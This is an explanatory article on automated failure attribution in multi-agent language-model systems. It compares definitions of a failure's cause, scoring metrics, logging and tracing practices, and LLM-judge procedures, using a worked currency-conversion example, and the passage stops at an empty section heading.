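# Automated failure attribution in interacting AI agent systems

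## What failure attribution asks and what counts as the cause

Failure attribution means finding out which part of a system made it fail. In artificial intelligence research, the term usually concerns groups of language-model agents that work on a problem together. When the group returns a wrong result, a developer wants to know which agent, and which of its actions, caused the failure. Developers have mostly done this by reading logs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating the work and formally defined the cause to look for. Much of the later research has adopted their definition.

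Researchers use at least three definitions of "the cause" of a failure, and applying them to the same run can identify three different steps. A method's accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it was measured against.

### One run in four steps

A large language model is a program that continues text. An agent is a large language model that can also use tools to act, such as by calling a search engine, running code or opening files, and that reads the results before it acts again. A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents that have separate roles and exchange messages.

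A hypothetical system has a planner, a searcher, an analyst and a checker. A user asks it for the combined revenue, in euros, of a company's German and American divisions.

1. The planner splits the question into parts: find both revenues, then add them. It leaves out that the answer must be in euros.
2. The searcher finds 40 million euros for the German division and 55 million dollars for the American one, and reports both correctly.
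3. The analyst adds 40 and 55 and writes "95 million".
4. The checker repeats the addition, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the answer.

At 1.10 dollars to the euro the right answer is 90 million euros, so the user receives a wrong one.

A run is one execution of the system on one task, from question to answer. A step is one action or message by one agent, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps. Zhang and colleagues write a trajectory as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action an agent takes in that state. They assume that exactly one agent acts at a time, and write $\phi(t)$ for the agent that acts at time $t$. A step number therefore also identifies an agent, as step 3 identifies the analyst.

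When several agents work at once, the order of the steps becomes less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in a transcript sorted by completion time, the worker whose result arrived last can look responsible for a conflict it did not cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, apply the same scheme to a single coding agent, treating its planning, orchestration and tool-use modules as the components that can be at fault.

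### What developers and investigators do with the answer

Zhang and colleagues describe building such systems as a loop in which developers run the system on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), work out which component caused the failures, change that component and run the benchmark again. Finding the component is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset. When an agent had browsed the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Mistakes also rarely show at once. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) says that an error can travel through many later exchanges before anyone sees a failure. In the revenue example, the user sees only the final 95 million.

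The repair depends on the diagnosis. A developer who holds the planner responsible will add a line to its prompt (its standing instructions) requiring every plan to state the unit of the answer. One who holds the analyst responsible might give it a currency converter, and one who suspects the checker will have it compare units as well as sums. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also lists retraining a model, removing a defective benchmark task and revising an incident report as possible consequences of a diagnosis. It distinguishes triage, which ranks steps for a person to look at, from a verdict, which names one step and needs enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. A method that is good enough for triage can still be far too weak for verdicts.

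Investigators who examine an incident after an agent has done harm treat the faulty step as one finding among several. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions hidden in a text that the agent reads, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstood request. It says that investigators would need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written from the insurer's perspective, recommends that incident reports cover all of these factors, and suggests that investigators also look at the organisational decisions behind the technical failure.

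Failure detection is a separate task from attribution. A detector works during the run and decides whether something has gone wrong so far. *ASCon* (2026) gives a language model the trajectory up to the present moment and instructs it not to report a failure merely because the task is unfinished or an agent is still exploring. Attribution starts after the run is over. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long runs, defines the task as using the complete record of a failed run. Attribution needs this hindsight because nobody could have known after step 1 of the example that the missing currency would make the run fail. A careful analyst might have converted the dollars without being told to. The two tasks can be combined, as in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where a filter picks out suspicious steps before a language model decides among them.

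A third question is who is to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). We can know that the analyst agent added amounts in different currencies without knowing who put it in charge of financial figures or who owes compensation to whom.

Even outside the law, causing something is different from being to blame for it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern treat causation as all-or-nothing, but responsibility and blame as matters of degree. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote mattered, so each supporter is less responsible, although each is still a cause of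 the victory. Blame also depends on what the agent knew. A planner with no reason to expect a figure in dollars would be less to blame for the same omission, even though the omission would still be a cause.

### The earliest decisive error

An everyday test of whether an event caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have changed without it. In the revenue run, several steps pass this test. The answer could have come out right if the planner had mentioned euros, if the analyst had converted the dollars, or if the checker had noticed the two currencies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that several steps can generally pass the test in such runs, because later checks could also have prevented the failure. People still usually settle on one cause, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, takes it as well known that their sense of what is normal affects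 the choice. A benchmark needs a firmer rule for choosing the cause.

The rule of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$ and replace it with a correct action. Leave every earlier step as it was, and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Call the resulting trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

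$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

that is, if correcting it turns the failure into a success. A run may contain several decisive errors. Writing $C(\tau)$ for the set of them, the target is the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,\in\, C(\tau)} t.$$

In the revenue run, $C(\tau)$ contains the planner's omission at step 1, the analyst's sum at step 3 and the checker's approval at step 4. The searcher made no mistake, so step 2 is not a candidate. The earliest decisive error is step 1, so the planner is the responsible agent.

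Choosing the earliest decisive mistake as the cause is a convention. It ensures that each failed run has at most one label, but has little other justification. *ReCast* (2026) uses the convention and notes that the other steps may also contain errors. *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and identifies the faulty step, to select the earliest mistake that was decisive for the failure.

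The clause about later steps causes more trouble. If every later step is assumed to be correct, then correcting any mistake leads to success, unless earlier steps have already ruined the run. Suppose the planner had misspelt the company's name and the searcher had silently corrected it. The misspelling did no harm, but a trajectory with the name corrected at step 1 and every later step done properly ends in success. The misspelling would therefore count as a decisive error and, because it came first, would be selected as the cause of the failure. This result is unintended, and later formulations explicitly exclude it. *LongRCA Bench* requires the error to remain unrepaired when the run ends, and *CoLFA* tells its judge to set aside errors that the agents later corrected.

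Another option is to drop the assumption, as *ReCast* does. Its definition has the system itself finish the run after the correction, with whatever skill it has. The answer then depends partly on chance, because the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes a different part of the rule. It defines the cause as the smallest set of steps $S$ whose correction would produce the expected output, with later steps free to adapt. If the searcher had also looked up the wrong year, a better plan alone might not have been enough, and the cause would be a pair of steps. When the smallest set has one member, the definition reduces to the usual one. The benchmark it uses records only one step per run.

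The labels in Who&When do not strictly follow the formula either. Human experts supplied these reference labels, the answers against which researchers score a method. Under their guideline, the experts first chose an agent, picking "the one that made the most serious mistake" if several had made mistakes, and then looked for a step by that agent. On the revenue run, an expert following this guideline could reasonably choose the analyst and step 3, while the formula gives step 1. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, the expert still had to choose an agent. Every failed run was therefore attributed to an agent, including any in which several reasonable actions had combined badly.

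### The step after which every continuation fails

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, on another idea. They look for the earliest point at which failure has become inevitable. Let $\tau_{\le t}$ be the trajectory up to and including step $t$, and let $\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})$ be the set of feasible continuations, meaning all the ways in which this system could validly go on from there. Let $\Omega = 1$ stand for success and $\Omega = 0$ for failure. The target is

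$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \Omega(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 0 \ \text{ for all } \tau' \in \mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t}) \,\},$$

where $\oplus$ joins the recorded beginning to a possible ending. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Under this definition, a mistake counts as the cause only if no later agent can still correct it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a fact two steps before a verifier that is supposed to catch such inventions. If the verifier lets the fact through, the failure belongs to the verifier's step, because the system could have recovered until then. In the revenue run, the checker could still have rejected the analyst's wrong sum. Failure became certain only when the checker approved it, so the target is step 4.

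Every failed run has a step at which failure becomes inevitable, even if it has no decisive error, because failure is inevitable by the last step at the latest. However, defining the cause as this step tends to place responsibility late in the run and on whoever checks the work. If a final checker can always send an answer back for another attempt, then every wrong answer is the checker's failure, however bad the earlier work was. That may be the right conclusion about a pharmacist who signs off prescriptions, but it is less useful to a developer whose analyst agent does consistently poor work.

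It is also hard to verify that all continuations fail. Suppose the checker notices mixed currencies one time in twenty. Someone who restarts the system 24 times after step 3 has about a 29% chance ($0.95^{24}$) of seeing no success, and would then wrongly conclude that the run was already lost. The experts who labelled TraceElephant instead read the complete trace, including the inputs each agent had received, and judged where failure became inevitable.

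### The largest drop in the chance of success

The third definition replaces possibility with probability. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the prefix value of a run at step $t$ as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ \text{budget } B - t\,].$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\pi$ is the agent's usual way of acting, $B$ is the total number of steps allowed, and $Y = 1$ means success. The formula gives the probability that the system succeeds if it continues normally from step $t$. One can estimate this probability by restoring the run to step $t$, letting the system continue many times and calculating the share of successes. Shen and colleagues did so for coding agents that work alone, but the definition also applies to a group if one resumes the whole group.

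Subtracting the value after a step from the value before it gives the drop at that step:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

Dividing the drop by the value at the start of the run, $V(h_0)$, gives the step's share of the whole loss, written $\rho_t$.

The cause is the step with the largest $\Delta_t$. Suppose that the revenue system solves this question in 60% of its attempts, and that its chances in the failed run develop like this:

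| Step | What happened | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The user asks the question | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | The planner omits the currency | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 2 | The searcher reports both figures | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | The analyst adds euros to dollars | 0.05 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 4 | The checker approves | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |

The chance of a right answer drops most at step 3. The planner's omission of the currency also lowered it, but the system would still have reached the right answer in 45% of cases, because the analyst often converts the figures unprompted. The checker's approval barely changed the chance, since this checker would nearly always have approved.

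On a failed run the shares always add up to 100%, because the drops add up to the whole distance from the starting value to zero. A step can also have a negative share. If the searcher had added a note that the figures were in different currencies, and the chance of success had risen from 0.45 to 0.50, that step's share would have been minus 8% and the later drops would have been larger in total. Responsibility is therefore a matter of degree. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating how much each agent's action contributes to a system-level risk relative to the others instead of searching for one decisive error.

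Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half of all the downward movement, and erosion otherwise. The revenue run is a cliff. If each of the four steps had accounted for a drop of 0.15, naming any one of them as the cause would have been arbitrary.

A drop measures an action against the agent's own average, so it understates mistakes that the agent makes often. Suppose the planner forgets the currency in half of its runs. The starting value of 0.60 is then the average of 0.45 for runs with a bad plan and 0.75 for runs with a good one. The omission lowers the value by 0.30 compared with a good plan, but the table shows a drop of only 0.15. If the planner forgot the currency in every run, the starting value would itself be 0.45 and the drop at step 1 would be zero. Drops therefore miss mistakes that an agent always makes, which is a serious gap for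 anyone trying to correct a badly written prompt, because a bad prompt produces this kind of mistake.

Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return, the earliest step from which the prefix value stays below a small threshold (they use 0.15), with statistical confidence, until the end of the run. It is easy to confuse with Chen and colleagues' inevitable failure. If there are enough reruns to establish the value of 0.05, the revenue run passes the point of no return at step 3, one step before failure becomes inevitable in the strict sense.

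### Three answers and their uses

The three definitions identify different causes in the revenue run: the planner at step 1 (earliest decisive error), the checker at step 4 (inevitable failure) and the analyst at step 3 (largest drop). They differ because each makes a different assumption about how the run could have continued. Finding the earliest decisive error means assuming that every agent does its job properly from the corrected step on. Failure is inevitable only when no continuation the system could produce, however unusual, would succeed. The largest drop is measured in prefix value, which depends on what the system usually does, including its mistakes.

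A developer who wants to improve the system's design should probably look for the earliest decisive error. It shows where the work first went wrong, and correcting it keeps the problem from reaching later agents. Assuming an idealised future does little harm here, because the developer can improve the later agents too. However, the label can fall on an early slip that seldom matters in practice.

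The step after which every continuation fails is the more natural target for testing safeguards. A hospital or bank that places a checker at the end of a chain of agents wants to know when the last chance of recovery passed and which agent had it. Chen and colleagues present their benchmark as an aid to developers in general, but their rule is most informative for systems in which some component has an explicit duty to verify.

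Prefix values are useful to a program that supervises runs and decides whether to continue or start again. It needs to compare the chance of success if the current run continues with the chance if a new run uses the remaining budget. After step 3 of the revenue run, these chances are 0.05 and as much as 0.60, so restarting is clearly better. But the best time to restart is not always right after the largest drop. Shen and colleagues restart as soon as a new run's chance of success is higher by 0.10. If the remaining budget still allowed the full 0.60, their rule would have stopped the revenue run after step 1, when its chance of success was 0.45.

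Researchers sometimes conflate these targets. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) aims to predict the earliest critical error, but it selects the step with the largest drop in estimated reward. If that reward tracked the chance of success perfectly, the method would select step 3 in the revenue run. That answer would be wrong on a benchmark that labels the earliest decisive error.

### Scoring an answer

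Most studies report how often a method agrees with the reference labels. Let $D$ be a set of failed runs. For each run, let $a^*$ and $t^*$ be the labelled agent and step, and $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{t}$ the ones that the method names. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, Chen and colleagues define

$$\text{agent accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a^*], \qquad \text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbb{1}[\hat{t} = t^*].$$

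Step accuracy within a tolerance $\delta$ also accepts near misses, so the condition becomes $|\hat{t} - t^*| \le \delta$.

When one agent acts at a time and the responsible agent is the one that acted at the labelled step, a method that identifies the correct step also identifies the correct agent. However, a method can name the correct agent but the wrong step, for example by choosing the wrong one of an agent's thirty actions. *LongRCA Bench* scores the responsible role and the faulty step separately, and the labelled role may differ from the one that produced the step, so identifying the correct step does not guarantee identifying the correct role.

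Tolerance makes sense for long logs, where a developer who lands within a few steps of the error will soon find it, but it can also make a method look more accurate than it is. On runs of up to 130 steps, Zhang and colleagues found that a model which read the whole log at once named the exact step in about 4% of cases and came within five steps in 43%. They did not compute the measure for their shorter runs, which had ten steps at most, because a window of five steps on either side would cover more than half of such a run. In the revenue example, step 2 is the only step at which nothing went wrong, yet a method that names it is correct within a tolerance of one, whether the label is the earliest decisive error at step 1 or the largest drop at step 3.

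All of these measures record agreement with a label, and the label is often someone's interpretation of the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that such an interpretation cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. For example, hard questions might produce both terse approvals from the checker and wrong answers, and someone reading many failed logs could easily mistake the terseness for the cause. They point out that researchers in this field already define causes by what would have happened otherwise, but many of their methods never run the alternative. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one at which a single corrected action would reverse the failure. They openly state that their judge does not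 carry out the correction but estimates its effect from the trajectory.

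## Recording a run so that its failure can be traced

Whichever definition of the cause a developer chooses, the search starts from what the system recorded. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote. For the revenue run, such a log would show the searcher reporting 40 million euros and 55 million dollars, and then the analyst answering "95 million", as if the analyst had carelessly ignored the currencies. But the framework, the software that passes messages between the agents, might have copied only the numbers into the analyst's input, without the currencies. In that case the analyst correctly added the numbers it received, and the developer should repair the framework. The developer can tell which happened only if the log also includes the analyst's input.

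Failures that cannot be reliably traced from the log seem to be common. Chen and colleagues examined the failed runs in Who&When, which records only outputs, and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the log.

### What each technique needs from the record

| Technique | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| A person or a language model reads the log | The task, each agent's role, and every input, output and tool result |
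| A program follows dependencies between steps | The origin of each message and of each part of an agent's input |
| A program compares failed runs with successful ones | The successful runs too, consistent names for agents and actions, and the versions of models and prompts |
| A developer replays the run from a chosen step | Exact model versions, prompts and sampling settings, and a snapshot of the environment before that step |
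| A developer repairs a step and checks the outcome | Everything a replay needs, and a way to grade the new answer |

Model versions are easy to record incorrectly because developers often request a model by a general name and the provider uses a dated version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a specification for recording what agents do, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. If the provider changes the version between two runs, someone comparing the runs may blame an agent for a difference that the new model caused.

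Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. The temperature sets how random the choice is, and a seed is a starting number for the random choices. According to the specification, using the same seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it. A replay that has to preserve the first ten steps should therefore reuse their recorded outputs instead of generating them again.

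A snapshot of the environment holds the files, databases and web pages that the agents read or changed. If the searcher's source publishes corrected figures the next day, a replay without a saved copy of the page will use different figures from the original run.

### Logs, traces and provenance

A log, in the narrow sense, is a list of events in time order. A trace also links the events. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as a chain of operations that usually begins when a request enters the system. Each operation is a span, with attributes such as the agent's name. Spans nest. For example, an analyst agent's step sits inside the span for the whole run, and the agent's call to the language model sits inside that step. Each message carries the trace's identifier, so the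 receiver's spans join the same chain.

Provenance is a record of which output came from which input. A trace can show that the analyst ran after the searcher in the same run without showing whether the analyst received the searcher's report.

A record of step 3 in the revenue run might look like this. The step, input, output and tool fields take their names from TraceElephant, and the others are added for illustration.

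```json
{
  "step_id": 3,
  "agent_name": "analyst",
  "parent_span": "revenue-run",
  "model": "example-model-2026-03",
  "prompt_version": "analyst-4",
  "temperature": 0.3,
  "input_context": "Add the revenues: 40 million, 55 million.",
  "built_from": ["step 1", "step 2"],
  "output_content": "95 million",
  "tool_logs": []
}
```

The parent field shows where the step sits in the trace, and the "built_from" field records provenance. With this record, a developer can see that the currencies disappeared before the analyst acted.

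### What TraceElephant records

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much such information helps. They collected 380 runs of three systems, of which 220 failed.

| System | Organisation | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | A controller assembles a new team of agents for each task | 147 | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents | 149 | 91 |
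| SWE-Agent | One coding agent with planning and tool-use modules | 84 | 44 |

Captain-Agent and Magentic-One worked on GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of questions that require multi-step research. SWE-Agent worked on SWE-Bench Verified, where the task is to fix problems in existing software.

Chen and colleagues recorded the runs by placing a small program between each system and its language model, without changing the agents' code. The program stored each request with its messages and settings and forwarded it to the model, then stored the reply and returned it to the system. It also captured tool calls and their results where it could observe them. Each run's metadata includes the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's documentation and code.

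When a recorder logs calls to the model, each call counts as a step. Magentic-One's runs average 28.8 model calls but look far longer in Who&When, because that dataset splits the choice of the next speaker into several steps. Captain-Agent has a component that runs code without calling a model, so this kind of recorder would not count its work as a step. Two recorders can therefore number the same run differently, which makes step accuracies from different benchmarks hard to compare.

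### How much the extra information helps

Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record and measured accuracy again, mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge either read the whole trace at once or worked as an agent that could look over all outputs and open individual steps. In both setups, it also had the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

| Visible to the judge | Whole trace: agent | Whole trace: step | Browsing: agent | Browsing: step |
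|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The inputs matter more than the metadata, especially for finding the exact step. Chen and colleagues report a gain of up to 76.5%, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. In absolute terms, the browsing judge found the right step in 13 more runs per hundred and still missed it in 70.

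Part of the gap arises because the people who labelled the benchmark's runs had read the inputs, so a judge without them was trying to match labels from people who had more information. This hardly weakens the practical lesson, since a developer with an output-only log also lacks the inputs.

Agents that browse the web or edit code caused about half or more of the failures, and planners and orchestrators caused 18–29%, depending on the system. In Magentic-One, early mistakes were especially hard to locate. The judge found the labelled step in 8% of cases when it lay in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Magentic-One's failures also cluster near the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that a badly divided task causes no visible problem until later work fails, whereas late errors tend to leave visible contradictions.

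TraceElephant also includes the running systems, so a method can test whether a suspect step caused the failure. In Chen and colleagues' version, the browsing judge names up to three suspect steps and predicts what each should have produced. The program then replays the run up to a suspect step, changes the request so that the agent avoids the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve.

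This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about two more correct answers per system and six among the 220 runs. Agent accuracy rose by less than one point. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy rose by only 1.5 points (26.1% to 27.6%). The test is weak because the same model supplies both the suspicion and the prediction, and because the replay stops after three steps, too early to show whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stop there because later chance events blur the comparison and because many of these systems fail for design reasons that one correction cannot fix. The result is therefore weak evidence of what full replays could achieve.

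### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A research team can write its own recorder, but companies that run agents from several suppliers need a shared format. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and collecting traces from any kind of software. Its semantic conventions standardize the names of operations and attributes, so one analysis program can read traces from different frameworks.

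OpenTelemetry's conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool. Each attribute of a span has a requirement level. The type of operation is required, and so is the provider for an agent or model call. Temperature and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) are recommended. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that recording software should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user chooses to record them. Tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are also optional.

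With these defaults, a trace of the revenue run would show four agents, their models and how long each took. It would contain no error code, because nothing crashed, and it would omit the numbers 40, 55 and 95. Even the weakest condition in TraceElephant's comparison included the outputs. A developer who wants to attribute failures must therefore change the settings before a failure happens.

A recorder can write a run's content directly into the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to test systems or to storage that satisfies privacy rules. Or it can put the content in separate storage and leave a reference in the span, which suits systems with real users because the company can restrict who opens the content. The version of OpenTelemetry's conventions from before June 2026 had no common way to write these references.

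Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the program decides whether to keep a run at its start, before any failure has occurred, a 10% sample loses about 90% of the failures. The conventions partly address this by having the recorder make the content available for upload even when the span is not selected.

The conventions remained unfinished in 2026. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they still had "Development" status, meaning that names and structures could change. It also reported that no date had been set for a stable version. Recent versions had added an operation for whole workflows and a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning. In June the project moved the conventions into their own repository, which, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), lets the group responsible for them work at its own pace. Wang (2026),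 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August.

Recorders built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old names until a user opts into the new ones, so two teams in one company can produce traces with different vocabularies, which makes their runs harder to compare. Each framework also needs its own adapter. OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) describes the work as finding places in the framework to attach the recorder, translating its operations into the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. If an adapter misses an operation, the trace looks as if the operation never happened, so a missing checker span could mean that the checker never ran or that the adapter didn't record it.

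### Recording messages between agents

llmmas-otel, a tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues, extends OpenTelemetry with structure specific to groups of agents. Once developers mark a few points in their existing code, the tool produces spans for the whole session, for phases such as planning and coding, for each agent's turn, and for each message sent and received. Each message span names the sender and recipient and carries an identifier, so a reader can follow one message from the planner to the coder.

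By default, the tool stores a short preview of each message and a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the message's text. Matching hashes at both ends show that the message arrived unchanged, without the tool having to store it in full. Different hashes show that the message changed, but not how. Hashes help less once the framework has inserted the message into a longer prompt, because the prompt's hash differs from the message's even if the message is intact. The lost currencies in the revenue run might have disappeared at that point.

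The tool can also disturb a run deliberately. Seyedghorban and colleagues validated it on 30 programming tasks, each repeated five times per condition, by delaying a single message or model call by one second. A simple system with a planner and a coder took on average 1.30 seconds longer after a delayed message. ChatDev, a larger system of software-writing agents, took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median was 6.6 seconds. A few very slow runs must therefore account for much of the average, and some of them may have been slow by chance. The experiment shows that the tool can place a disturbance and measure its effect on time, but it does not test attribution. The tool cannot yet rank possible causes, so developers have to inspect the traces themselves.

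### Parallel agents, outside agents and hidden reasoning

When agents work in parallel, often on machines whose clocks disagree slightly, message links give a more reliable order than timestamps, since an agent must send a message before another can receive it. If no chain of messages connects two steps, neither can have influenced the other through messages, regardless of their timestamps. They can still interact through a shared file, such as a table in which one search agent overwrites another's figure. A trace of messages would not show the overwrite, so the recorder would also have to store which version of the table each agent read and wrote.

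There is a similar gap when part of the work happens at another company. OpenTelemetry's conventions treat a remote agent as a service that the caller contacts, and the caller's trace can hold the agent's name and address, the request and the reply. If the revenue system bought its figures from a data provider's agent, the developer could tell that the provider returned a wrong number, but not whether its agent had misread a page or queried the wrong database. To find out, the developer would need the provider to continue the trace on its side and share it. The provider may well refuse, since the trace could expose its prompts and its other customers' data. The developer could then attribute the failure only to the provider as a whole, which may be enough to decide to switch suppliers.

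Some of the record is missing even for a single agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in a trajectory: the agent's internal reasoning, its response, its actions and what it observes. Commercial providers often return only a summary of the reasoning, or none. The new token count measures only how much a model reasoned. Chen and colleagues consider missing reasoning less serious than missing inputs, because the inputs establish what an agent could have known when it acted. Their argument is plausible for deciding which step went wrong, although they did not test it by removing reasoning text. The reasoning would be more useful for deciding why an agent ignored a currency sign that it did receive, though a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer.

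### The cost of keeping everything

Full records are large. Huo and colleagues put long tasks at more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and mention loan applications that could involve hundreds of calls to other programs. Recording inputs multiplies the volume, because each agent's input may repeat the conversation so far. If a run has $n$ steps, every step adds $m$ tokens and every agent receives the whole history, then the outputs amount to $nm$ tokens and the inputs to

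$$m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If each step's input includes the output of every earlier step, a run of 30 steps that each produce 500 tokens has 15,000 tokens of output and 217,500 of input. Storing each message once and listing which messages went into each input avoids most of the repetition. But the list must be exact. If the framework shortened a message before passing it on, a reference to the original hides the fault the developer is looking for.

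Privacy is harder to deal with than volume. Inputs can contain customers' names, confidential documents and passwords that a tool returned. TraceElephant could avoid the problem by using public benchmark tasks and a browser without personal data, filtering out file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspecting every run before release. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers of such traces could also replace sensitive fields with hashes. A hospital cannot choose harmless tasks, and if it hashes the inputs, whoever reads the trace has little more to work with than in the "no inputs" row of the table above, where step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. Storing the inputs separately with restricted access keeps the evidence intact, but the hospital then still holds the sensitive data.

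### Logs that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges some operators to keep logs whether or not they plan to investigate failures. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules would probably not cover the revenue system, but they could cover a bank's loan agents.

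The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but not what the logs must contain, and it does not mention the messages between agents or the input each agent received. A bank might therefore argue that a log of applications, decisions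 and human reviews is enough. Such a log could show that the system rejects too many applicants from one district, but not which agent had misread an income statement.

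## Asking a language model to find the faulty step in the log

The simplest way to diagnose a failed run is to give its log to a language model and ask which step went wrong. The model needs no special training and no access to the system that failed. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways to prompt the model, and later papers use these as standard baselines.

### Three judging procedures

In the whole-log procedure, the judge receives the task and the complete log in a single call and must give an agent, a step number and a reason. The prompt requires the judge to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

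In the step-by-step procedure, a program gives the judge the task and the first step, and prompts it to decide whether that step contains an error that could hinder the solution. After each no, the program adds the next step and repeats the prompt. The search ends at the first yes, or returns nothing if there is none.

Binary search starts with the whole log. The judge chooses the half more likely to contain the decisive mistake, the program discards the other half, and the process repeats until one step remains.

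The procedures differ greatly in how many tokens the model must process. Let $n$ be the number of steps, $T$ the average number of tokens in a step, $C$ the number of tokens in the task and instructions, and $k$ the step at which a step-by-step search stops. The last column assumes 30 steps of 500 tokens each and $C = 300$.

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Input tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
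| Whole log | 1 | $C + nT$ | 15,300 |
| Step by step | $k$ | $kC + T\,k(k+1)/2$ | 30,500 if it stops at step 10, 241,500 if it reaches step 30 |
| Binary search | $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ | just under $C\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2nT$ | about 30,600 |

Each procedure also has its own typical error. A whole-log judge often names the right agent and the wrong step.

A step-by-step judge cannot see later steps, so in the revenue run it would probably miss the planner's omission and stop at the analyst's sum. It can also stop too early by objecting to a harmless step, which becomes more likely as the log gets longer. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps and the real mistake is at step 16, the search reaches that step in only 46% of runs ($0.95^{15}$). The search also ends early at a mistake that a later agent corrects, even though that mistake did not cause the failure.

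In binary search, the judge cannot recover from a wrong choice. A 30-step log takes five choices, so a judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time finds the faulty step in 33% of cases ($0.8^5$). The judge also loses context as the search narrows. If it chooses the second half of the revenue run, it no longer has the planner's instruction when it decides between the analyst and the checker.

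### The Who&When experiment

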